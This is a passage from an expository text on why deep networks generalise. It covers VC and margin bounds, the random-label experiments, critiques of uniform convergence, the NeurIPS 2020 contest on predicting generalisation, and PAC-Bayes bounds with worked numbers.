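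A network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units that takes small colour images of 2,352 numbers each and gives a yes-or-no answer has about 1.2 million weights. Its VC dimension is at most about 38 million, according to an explicit version of the upper bound. The construction that Baum and Haussler used gives a lower bound. Two ReLU units can imitate one threshold unit on any finite set of inputs, so the 512 units can replace 256 threshold units, which can shatter a set of 256 × 2,352 = 602,112 points.

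With 50,000 training images, even the lower figure makes the classic bound useless. Up to a constant, the best possible error guarantee that depends only on the VC dimension is d/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of training images. Setting the constant to 1 gives 602,112/50,000, an error bound of about 1,200%. The bound of Blumer and colleagues needs about 18 million images to fall below 100%.

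Better constants would not help, because the network can shatter more than 100,000 points. By Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's result on shattered sets, no training procedure given 50,000 examples can then reliably reach a low error on every distribution that some setting of the weights fits perfectly. A stronger guarantee for this network must use information about the data or the learned function, not only about the rules that the network can compute.

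### The random-label experiment

A network might be able to represent millions of useless rules that gradient descent never finds, in which case its effective capacity would be much smaller than its VC dimension. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels that stayed fixed during training. They used the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings both times.

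Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. They used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks with 512 units in each hidden layer. The table gives the results, in per cent, for networks trained without explicit regularisation (the usual measures against overfitting).

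| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
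| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The networks memorised almost all of the random labels, whereas guessing would get 10% right. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random ones. They had evidently learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

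The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same architecture reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising a dataset does not take an especially large network. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each, which for CIFAR-10 comes to 102,352 weights. The construction projects all the images onto a line so that no two share a position, then uses n hidden units, each of which switches on just before one of the images. The first image activates only the first unit, the second image activates the first two, and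 so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, setting each image's label without changing the earlier ones.

### What regularisation changed

If networks generalised because of explicit regularisation, removing it should ruin their test accuracy, and keeping it should prevent them from memorising noise. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions with three common regularisation methods. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as random crops. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training.

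On CIFAR-10, random crops and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, and AlexNet's from 76.07% to 81.22%. Weight decay alone changed the test accuracy of the fully connected networks by less than one percentage point. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where data augmentation, weight decay and dropout together raised test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%. Data augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%.

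Regularisation mostly failed to prevent memorisation. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10 with weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge. Weight decay can therefore prevent memorisation, but a network can generalise well without it, since AlexNet reached 76.07% test accuracy on the true labels with no regularisation.

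### Why the class alone cannot explain the difference

For Inception on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels. The VC dimension and the number of weights were the same in both runs because they are properties of the class of rules. An upper bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must hold for both runs, so it must be at least about 90 points and cannot explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels.

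The argument also applies to some more refined measures. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels on the training inputs. It ignores the true labels, and for these networks it is close to its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the learned rule can change when one training example is replaced, but by definition its bound must hold for every possible labelling.

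Counting weights also fails to rank the networks correctly. The fully connected network with one hidden layer has the fewest weights of the five but the lowest test accuracy. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that adding hidden units increases the capacity of the class but can lower the error on new data, even when the training error stays the same.

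The experiment refutes the idea that networks generalise because their capacity is small relative to the number of training examples. It doesn't contradict the VC theorems, because a guarantee of at most 1,200% error holds for both random and true labels.

### The reply from soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that learning theory has had the tools to explain this result for decades. In Wilson's view, a learner can use a very flexible class of rules and still generalise, as long as it has a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some of the rules that fit the data over others.

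Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial fits them with a nearly straight line, because the penalty is larger for the higher terms. If the data are pure noise, it fits them using the higher terms. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method. The Gaussian process fits every label, and its test accuracy declines steadily as more labels become random. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can memorise noise and also generalise from real data.

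The formal part of the reply is a bound that depends on which rule the learner chooses. Before seeing the data, one assigns each rule h in a countable class a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The earlier argument for a finite class in effect divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules. This proof modifies it by giving each rule h the share P(h) · δ. A rule with a larger share gets a tighter bound, and the total probability of failure is still at most δ. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to distributions over rules.

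One natural choice gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. If a trained network can be compressed to a file of C bits, P(h) can be about 2^(−C), apart from a small correction. For 50,000 training images and no training error, the formula gives the following bounds:

| Length of the description | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|
| 38.7 million bits (1,209,866 weights at 32 bits each) | about 1,640% |
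| 166,000 bits (about the minimum for 50,000 random labels in ten classes) | about 107% |
| 4,000 bits | about 17% |

The middle row shows why the bound can distinguish the two runs of the random-label experiment. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the images. The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so for almost every labelling, any rule that reproduces it must have a very small weight. No P chosen in advance can therefore give a useful bound for a network that has memorised typical random labels, but a useful bound remains possible for a network that has learned the true labels. This answers the complaint by Zhang and colleagues that no precise measure was known under which these networks are simple.

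Wilson cites a 2022 bound of this kind that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence, and others that give meaningful guarantees for language models with billions of weights. Such bounds are hard to achieve. Even with no training error, the plain formula gives a 16.6% bound only if the preference fixed in advance is strong enough that about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, can pick out the trained network (last row of the table).

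### How much the reply explains

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of this kind. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a class of rules with good generalisation. The newer explanations rely on the "simplicity" of an individual trained model, meaning properties such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties with good generalisation, so using the familiar name hides a substantive assumption that they are connected.

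Wilson's bound applies to individual rules, but it is not the missing theorem, because it holds for any weighting fixed in advance, including one that favours long and complicated rules. Giving a large weight to the rule "cat or dog, XOR pixel colour" from the red-pixel example would produce an equally valid bound for images with red pixels. The bound gives a stronger guarantee when the heavily weighted rules fit the data well, so favouring short descriptions helps only if short rules happen to fit.

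The rest of the explanation therefore depends on the empirical claims that real data have regularities that compressible rules can capture, and that training tends to find such rules. Wilson cites evidence for both, including a finding that larger language models are more strongly biased towards simple outputs. This bias does not seem to depend on stochastic gradient descent. In one study Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network that fitted the data, and it generalised about as well as a trained one. A possible reason is that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights, but Wilson still regards the stronger bias of larger models as an open question.

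One can also look for the explanation entirely in the data. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a bound on the in-distribution generalisation gap that depends on the Rényi entropy of the data distribution and not on the model. Rényi entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Random labels raise the entropy, which loosens the bound. But the number of examples needed to guarantee a small gap grows exponentially with the entropy. If all examples are equally likely, the exponential of the entropy is the number of possible examples. For photographs, which rarely repeat, this is probably far more than 50,000.

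Unlike a VC bound, a bound that ignores the model can differ between true and random labels. But it can't differ between architectures, so it gives the same value for Inception and the fully connected networks on the same images, although their test accuracies differ by more than 30 points. To account for the effects of both labels and architecture, a measure has to depend on the function that a particular network has learned from particular data. Measures that divide the norm of the weights by the output margin depend on this function, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that they are higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on true labels.

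## Margins as predictors of test error

Bartlett (1998) combined the size of the weights with the output margin well before deep learning. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* used the two to explain why networks often need far fewer training examples than the VC bounds suggest. If a network has small weights and still gives clearly positive or clearly negative outputs on most training examples, the bound on its in-distribution error depends on the size of the weights and not on their number.

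### Small weights and clear outputs

The argument replaces the VC dimension with a version that ignores small differences in output. A class of real-valued functions, whose signs give the labels, shatters a set of points at scale γ if each point has a threshold such that, for every labelling, some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold at every positive point and at least γ below it at every negative point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. A network with small weights cannot change its output much between similar inputs, so a class of these networks may produce every labelling of a set of points without shattering the set at scale γ.

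The conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization*, gives the bound for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every function in the class satisfies

true error < (share of training examples with the wrong sign or an output smaller than γ in size) + √( (2/m) · (d · ln(50em/d) · log₂(1250m) + ln(4/δ)) ),

where d is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. Consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and n inputs between −B and B, in which the sizes of the weights going into any one unit add up to at most A. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its fat-shattering dimension is at most

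B² · A⁶ · log(n) / γ⁴.

The expression does not include the number of hidden units, so the bound covers networks of any width, a class whose VC dimension is infinite. Doubling A multiplies the expression by 64, and doubling γ divides it by 16. The dependence on the weights becomes much steeper with depth, since the exponent of A is ℓ(ℓ + 1) for a network with ℓ layers, or 30 for five layers.

This is consistent with the lower bounds on sample size, which apply when the learner and the error estimate use only the number of training mistakes. Training on squared error uses more information, because it pushes outputs towards −1 and 1. If the average squared error is 0.01, for example, at most 4% of the training examples can have an output with the wrong sign or a magnitude below 0.5.

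The bound is still far too loose to give a practical error estimate. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the added term falls below 100% only if d is at most about 85, and even d = 1 adds 13 percentage points. The bound was useful instead for identifying a different quantity to control. Bartlett noted that it supported two techniques already in use, weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

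### The dispute over boosting

Margins also became the leading explanation of how boosting generalises. Boosting combines many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, by a weighted vote. Each new classifier is trained with more emphasis on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. Every round makes the combined classifier more complex, yet its test error often keeps falling after its training error has reached zero.

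Schapire, Freund and colleagues explained this in 1998 by the margin of the vote, which is the weighted share of votes for the correct label minus the largest share for a wrong one. If 80% of the weighted vote goes to the correct label and 20% to one wrong label, the margin is 0.6. Further rounds can increase the margins even after no training errors remain. Their bound on test error depends on the share of training examples with small margins, the number of examples and the complexity of the individual trees, but not on the number of trees.

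Breiman tested the margin explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, an algorithm that maximises the smallest margin on the training set. Arc-gv achieved larger smallest margins than AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, but had a higher test error. Breiman had tried to keep the trees used by the two algorithms equally complex by giving them the same number of leaves.

In 2006, Reyzin and Schapire found that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, and so more complex, although both had the same number of leaves. They then repeated the comparison with trees that split only once. Arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins over most of the training set and a lower test error. The margin explanation therefore held up in a weaker form. Margins are comparable only between classifiers of similar complexity, and the smallest margin is a poor guide to the rest of the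 distribution.

### Dividing the margin by the size of the weights

Vote shares add to 1, but a network's scores have no fixed scale. In the papaya network, for example, doubling the last layer's parameters doubles the output margin without changing any decision. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a margin bound is not valid without some normalisation, because rescaling alone could otherwise make the bound arbitrarily small.

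One remedy is to divide the margin by the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input moves. The two layers of the papaya network have spectral norms of 2 and about 8.25, so the product is 16.5 and the normalised margin is 0.4/16.5, or 0.024. Doubling the last layer doubles both the margin and the product, to 0.8 and 33, so the normalised margin is still 0.024. In the original network, the "tasty" score changes at a rate of at most 8.5 anywhere in the plane, about half the limit of 16.5.

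Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind for any number of classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with L layers and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

true error ≤ (share of training examples with an output margin of at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ · R · ln(W) / (γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ),

where R, the spectral complexity, is

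R = (ρ₁s₁ · ρ₂s₂ · … · ρ_L s_L) · ( (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of training examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖ = B√m.
- W is the largest number of inputs or units in any layer.
- sᵢ is the spectral norm of the weights in layer i.
- ρᵢ is the most that the layer's nonlinear function can stretch a difference between two inputs. It is 1 for ReLU.
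- bᵢ measures how far the layer is from reference weights chosen before training, which may all be zero. For each unit, one takes the length of the difference between its incoming weights and the reference, then adds these lengths over the layer.
- Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

If the reference weights are zero and we ignore the offsets, the second factor of R for the papaya network is about 3.4, so R is about 56. Doubling the last layer doubles both b₂ and s₂, so the second factor doesn't change and R doubles along with the margin. Width and depth appear explicitly only in logarithms, but they can still affect R through the norms.

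The proof again counts networks, after replacing each layer's weights with the nearest entry from a finite list of weight matrices. This introduces an error in the layer's output, which each later layer can multiply by at most ρᵢsᵢ. If the error in the final scores is small compared with γ, the approximate network can replace the original. A larger margin permits a coarser list, so there are fewer networks to count.

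Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure on AlexNet, trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases. After division by R‖X‖/m, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

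The normalised margins also reflected the difficulty of different datasets, and were much larger for the easy MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10. But the margins for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. AlexNet had a large test error on CIFAR-100, but its true labels can be learned, unlike random ones, so the measure gives only a rough ranking of difficulty.

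A similar bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory. It requires that, with probability at least one half, random noise added to the weights changes every score by less than γ/4, as Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*. A network with large margins tolerates more noise, so its weights need less precision, which lowers the complexity term in the bound. Earlier proofs added equally strong noise to every weight. Yi and colleagues adjust the noise to how sensitive the scores are to each weight, and derive bounds that are comparable to the earlier ones or tighter.

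### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound on test error can be numerically loose and still rise and fall with the error. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that spectral margin bounds sometimes fail to do even this. They trained fully connected networks, five layers deep and 1,024 units wide, on MNIST training sets of different sizes. Each run used one example per gradient step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had an output margin of at least 10.

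The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 63% and make the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds rose because of their numerators, in which the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to m and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. Choosing a larger γ did not help. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the result depends on how one trains the network. A crude VC bound, by contrast, falls as 1/√m whatever the batch size.

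Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence, the strategy of bounding the difference between true and training error for all classifiers in a class at once. They used a linear classifier to prove that this strategy can fail even if one shrinks the class to the classifiers that the training procedure produces.

In their example, a few numbers in each input indicate the label and the other D numbers are random noise. The classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on m training examples. The useful numbers then add 4 to the score of the correct label on every input. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 to this score, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise moves the score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(m/D). If D is 1,000 times m, the standard deviation is about 1, and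 the classifier is wrong on about 4 new examples in 100,000.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the score for the correct label to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Yet the altered dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform bound must therefore also hold for this classifier on the altered dataset, where its error is 100% while its true error is almost 0. This forces the bound close to 100%, although the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

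They found the same effect in a trained network. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to tell them apart, and its test error fell about as 1/√m. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny distortions near the training data. These distortions would rarely affect how the network classifies a new input, but they would make a uniform bound too loose to be useful.

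Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the learned classifier. For a learned classifier h and a stand-in Q, the expected generalisation gap of h is the sum of three expected differences:

- the true error of h minus the true error of Q
- the true error of Q minus the training error of Q
- the training error of Q minus the training error of h.

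Uniform convergence only has to bound the second difference. In the linear example, Q could be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this and objected that a bound on the simplified classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalises. The other two differences are meant to supply the rest of the explanation.

Negrea and colleagues work through an example with binary strings. Their classifier is wrong only on strings outside the training set whose opposites, with every digit flipped, are in it. With 50,000 training strings of 40 digits, the true error is below one in 20 million. But the classifier gets almost all the opposites of its training strings wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The stand-in effectively redraws the first k digits of the training strings at random for every prediction. Its true error is just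 as small, and it is rarely wrong on the opposites. With k = 30, their formula bounds the original classifier's expected gap at about 0.025%.

They give a similar analysis of linear regression with more features than examples. These cases show that the failure of a direct uniform bound does not rule out an indirect one, but they do not provide a stand-in for a deep network trained on images, so the reply does not fix the bounds that grew on MNIST.

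### Margins inside the network

A generalisation measure can also be useful without a proof if it predicts the results of real networks. A team at Google Research took this approach in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measuring margins at the input and three hidden layers of each network. They approximated hidden-layer margins the same way as input margins, but divided the score difference by how fast it changes with the layer's output instead of the input.

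Rescaling a network's weights can change its hidden margins without changing its scores. In the papaya network, the fruit at (0.7, 0.6) has hidden values of 0.3 and 0 and a hidden margin of 0.4/8.25, or about 0.049. Multiplying the first layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged but raises the hidden margin to about 0.49. The team therefore computed the variance of each unit's output over the training set, added the variances within a layer and divided the margins by the square root of the sum. In the example, this divisor also grows by a factor of 10, so the normalised margin stays the same.

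They summarised the normalised margins at each layer by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles and the two ends of the distribution after excluding outliers. A linear regression on the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers per network predicted the in-distribution generalisation gap. Using logarithms in effect multiplies the margins of different layers instead of adding them.

The test covered 216 convolutional networks with nine layers and 540 residual networks with 32 layers and connections that skip over some of them. The networks differed in settings such as width, weight decay, normalisation and data augmentation, and some of the convolutional ones were trained on data with 20% random labels. Gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks and from 1 to 75 for the residual networks on CIFAR-100.

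The table shows R² on networks left out of the regression. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the regression did worse than predicting the average gap every time.

| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
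| Best single layer, normalised | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins with spectral normalisation | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
| An earlier approximation to the input margin | negative | negative | negative |

Hidden layers thus carried information that the input and output margins lacked. For the residual networks on CIFAR-10, no single layer was enough. The comparison with the spectral measure is a little unfair, as the team acknowledged, because Bartlett and colleagues designed that measure to give an upper bound rather than an accurate estimate.

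The fits are impressive, but fitting the regression requires many similar networks whose test accuracy is already known. The left-out networks came from the same set of architectures and settings, so the result does not show that the same coefficients would work for a new kind of network. A small gap also does not guarantee a low test error, because some of the small gaps came from heavy weight decay, which lowered the training accuracy.

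### The 2020 contest

A contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, removed the regression step. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, invited entrants to submit measures that predict how well networks generalise, and tested them on networks the entrants had not seen. Each measure took a trained network and its training data, and had to return one number. The contest ran from July to the start of November, according to CodaLab's *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020).

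Mouton and colleagues report that the competition used 550 networks in eight groups, trained on six image datasets. Entrants could develop their measures on four groups and were ranked on the other four. All the networks had almost no training loss, so ranking them by generalisation gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

The score was based on conditional mutual information, which is how much a measure reduces uncertainty about the generalisation gap once certain training settings are known. If deeper networks in a group generalise better, a measure that only tracks depth would appear to predict generalisation. Conditioning on settings such as depth keeps these correlations from raising the score.

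Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplied two measures. One compares the spread of each class in a hidden layer with the distance between class centres. The other is how often the network mislabels a blend of two training images from the same class. The entry's average score on the four final groups was 22.9. Their two entries based on hidden margins, measured on blended or otherwise altered images, averaged 13.9 and 9.3.

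They also tested older measures on two of the development groups, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Product of spectral norms over output margin | 1.54 | 5.13 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |
| Hidden margins | 1.87 | 39.95 |
| Hidden margins on blended images | 1.11 | 47.33 |
| Winning entry | 0.00 | 32.05 |

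The VC dimension probably scored zero because it depends only on the architecture, which the score already accounts for. The winning entry also scored zero on CIFAR-10, and on the final groups its scores ranged from 9.2 to 44.0. No measure in the table worked well on both datasets. Hidden margins had predicted the gaps of CIFAR-10 networks well in the regression, but they predicted almost nothing about this group when reduced to one number and scored this way.

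The successful entries also relied partly on making new test images from the training data. Mouton and colleagues cite a later method that measures accuracy on images from a generative model. The method predicts generalisation very well but does not identify any property of a network that makes it generalise.

### Input margins and unusual training examples

Input margins avoid the problem of scale, because all networks trained on the same data have the same input space. Their poor record as predictors therefore needs another explanation. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, looked for one in the margins of individual training examples. They trained fully connected networks of increasing width on MNIST with 20% of the training set corrupted. In some runs they gave the corrupted images wrong labels, and in others they replaced the images with random noise but kept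 the labels. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% corruption. To measure each margin, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is slower than using an approximation but more precise.

As theory suggests, wider networks had larger average margins and lower error on new images. But mislabelled examples and noise images both had much smaller margins than clean examples, and on MNIST only the wrong labels noticeably harmed generalisation, so the small margins on the noise images were misleading.

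Mislabelled images and noise images probably have small margins for different reasons. A mislabelled image usually has correctly labelled images of another class close by. The boundary has to pass between them, so the margin of each can be no larger than the distance between them. The noise images in the MNIST experiment were far from everything else, so this limit does not explain their small margins. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that training does little to move the boundary away from such isolated points. Comparing networks by average margin is therefore fair only if their training sets contain similar shares of both kinds of example.

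Mouton and colleagues identified a second problem, the direction in which one measures. The nearest boundary may lie in a direction in which real images never vary, like the border pixels of MNIST. They therefore proposed constrained margins, which allow an input to move only in the few directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions without using the labels. If P is the matrix whose rows are the chosen directions, the first approximation to the margin is

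(score of the correct class − score of another class) / ‖P · (gradient of this difference)‖.

The method moves the input a short way towards the nearest boundary in this restricted space, reapplies the formula and repeats until the distance settles. It keeps every pixel within the range found in the dataset. An automatic rule selected three to eight directions for each dataset, although the images have hundreds or thousands of pixels.

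Mouton and colleagues developed the method using only the four public groups, then tested it on the contest's networks. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between the average margin and test accuracy. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

| Training images | Constrained margin | Plain input margin | Hidden margin, first layer |
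|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

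An average of 0.66 means that constrained margins ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, compared with 62% for plain input margins. On the contest's own score, they averaged 27.0 across the four final groups, above the winning entry's 22.9. Margins measured in directions with less variation predicted less well, and on CIFAR-10 the correlation eventually became negative. This supports the idea that plain input margins fail because they mostly measure irrelevant directions.

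The measure still has weaknesses. Networks of different depths often follow separate relationships between margin and accuracy, so comparing margins across depths can mislead. On CINIC-10 without batch normalisation, the measure did worse than plain input margins, and no single training setting explained why.

Constrained margins also predict in-distribution accuracy by discarding information that could matter after a distribution shift. In the red-pixel example, the top-left pixel is the same in every training image, so none of the chosen directions changes it. Suppose one network has learned "cat or dog" and another the XOR rule, and the two give identical scores whenever the pixel is red. Their constrained margins are then identical too. A plain input margin can reflect a boundary that an image crosses when only that pixel changes, but in these tests it predicted accuracy on ordinary test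 images much less well.

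## Forty measures compared on thousands of trained networks

A measure can seem to predict generalisation well on one group of networks and fail on the next, as hidden margins did in the 2020 contest. Most researchers who propose a measure test it on only a few networks. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). The measures included the VC dimension, output margins, spectral bounds, the path norm, distance from initialisation, sharpness and PAC-Bayes measures. This study and the later ones in this section concern in-distribution generalisation.

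### Path norm, distance and sharpness

A path through a network runs from one input, through one unit in each hidden layer, to one score. To compute the path norm, one multiplies the weights along each path, squares each product, adds the squares and takes the square root. The papaya network has eight paths. The four that lead to "not tasty" each have a product of 0, and the four that lead to "tasty" have products of 2, 2, −8 and −8. Without the offsets, the path norm is √(4 + 4 + 64 + 64), or about 11.7.

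Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the last layer's weights by 10 raised the hidden margin tenfold. The same change leaves the path norm at 11.7 but raises the sum of the squared weights from 72 to about 401. Doubling only the last layer, however, doubles the path norm, so some versions of the measure divide the path norm by the output margin.

Distance from initialisation measures how far the trained weights are from their random starting values. If training has barely moved the weights, the network is one of a limited set close to the starting point, however many weights it has. Some theories therefore predict that networks generalise better when they stay closer to their starting point.

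Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights are slightly changed. Jiang and colleagues measured it by searching for the largest change that, even in the worst direction, kept the training error at or below 10%. The smaller this change, the sharper the solution. In one version, the limit on each weight's change is proportional to the weight's size, so a limit of 5% lets a weight of 2 change by up to 0.1 and a weight of −8 by up to 0.4. In the papaya network, the fruit at (0.7, 0.6) keeps its label "tasty" under any change of up to about 8% in each weight and offset.

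The idea that flat solutions generalise better predates deep learning. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the weights of a flat solution need less precision, so the network has a shorter description. Interest revived in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues found that training with large batches tended to produce sharper solutions and worse results on new data.

### A PAC-Bayes bound below 100%

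PAC-Bayes theory turns flatness into a guarantee for a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q every time it classifies an input. One first fixes another distribution P over the weights, before seeing the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every distribution Q then satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ),

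where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q lies from P. It is the average, over weights drawn from Q, of the logarithm of their probability density under Q divided by their density under P. If Q always picks the same rule h from a countable class, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which gives almost the same bound as the one for rules with short descriptions.

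A common choice for Q is to add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each trained weight. If P adds the same noise to the starting weights, then

KL(Q‖P) = (distance from initialisation)² / (2σ²).

With a distance of 10 and σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000. A flatter solution at the same distance that tolerates twice as much noise has a divergence of 1,250. The bound therefore combines distance from initialisation with an average form of sharpness, a connection that Neyshabur and colleagues drew in 2017.

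In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believed were the first error bounds below 100% for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They centred P on the random starting weights and Q, at first, on the trained weights. They then ran gradient descent for another 200,000 steps to minimise the bound, adjusting the centre of Q and the amount of noise on each weight.

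| Units in each hidden layer | Parameters | Test error, original network | Test error, randomised network | Bound for randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

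The randomised version of the first network had a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144. The formula above would give a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained 16.1% with a tighter form of the formula, which limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and true error rates instead of the difference between them.

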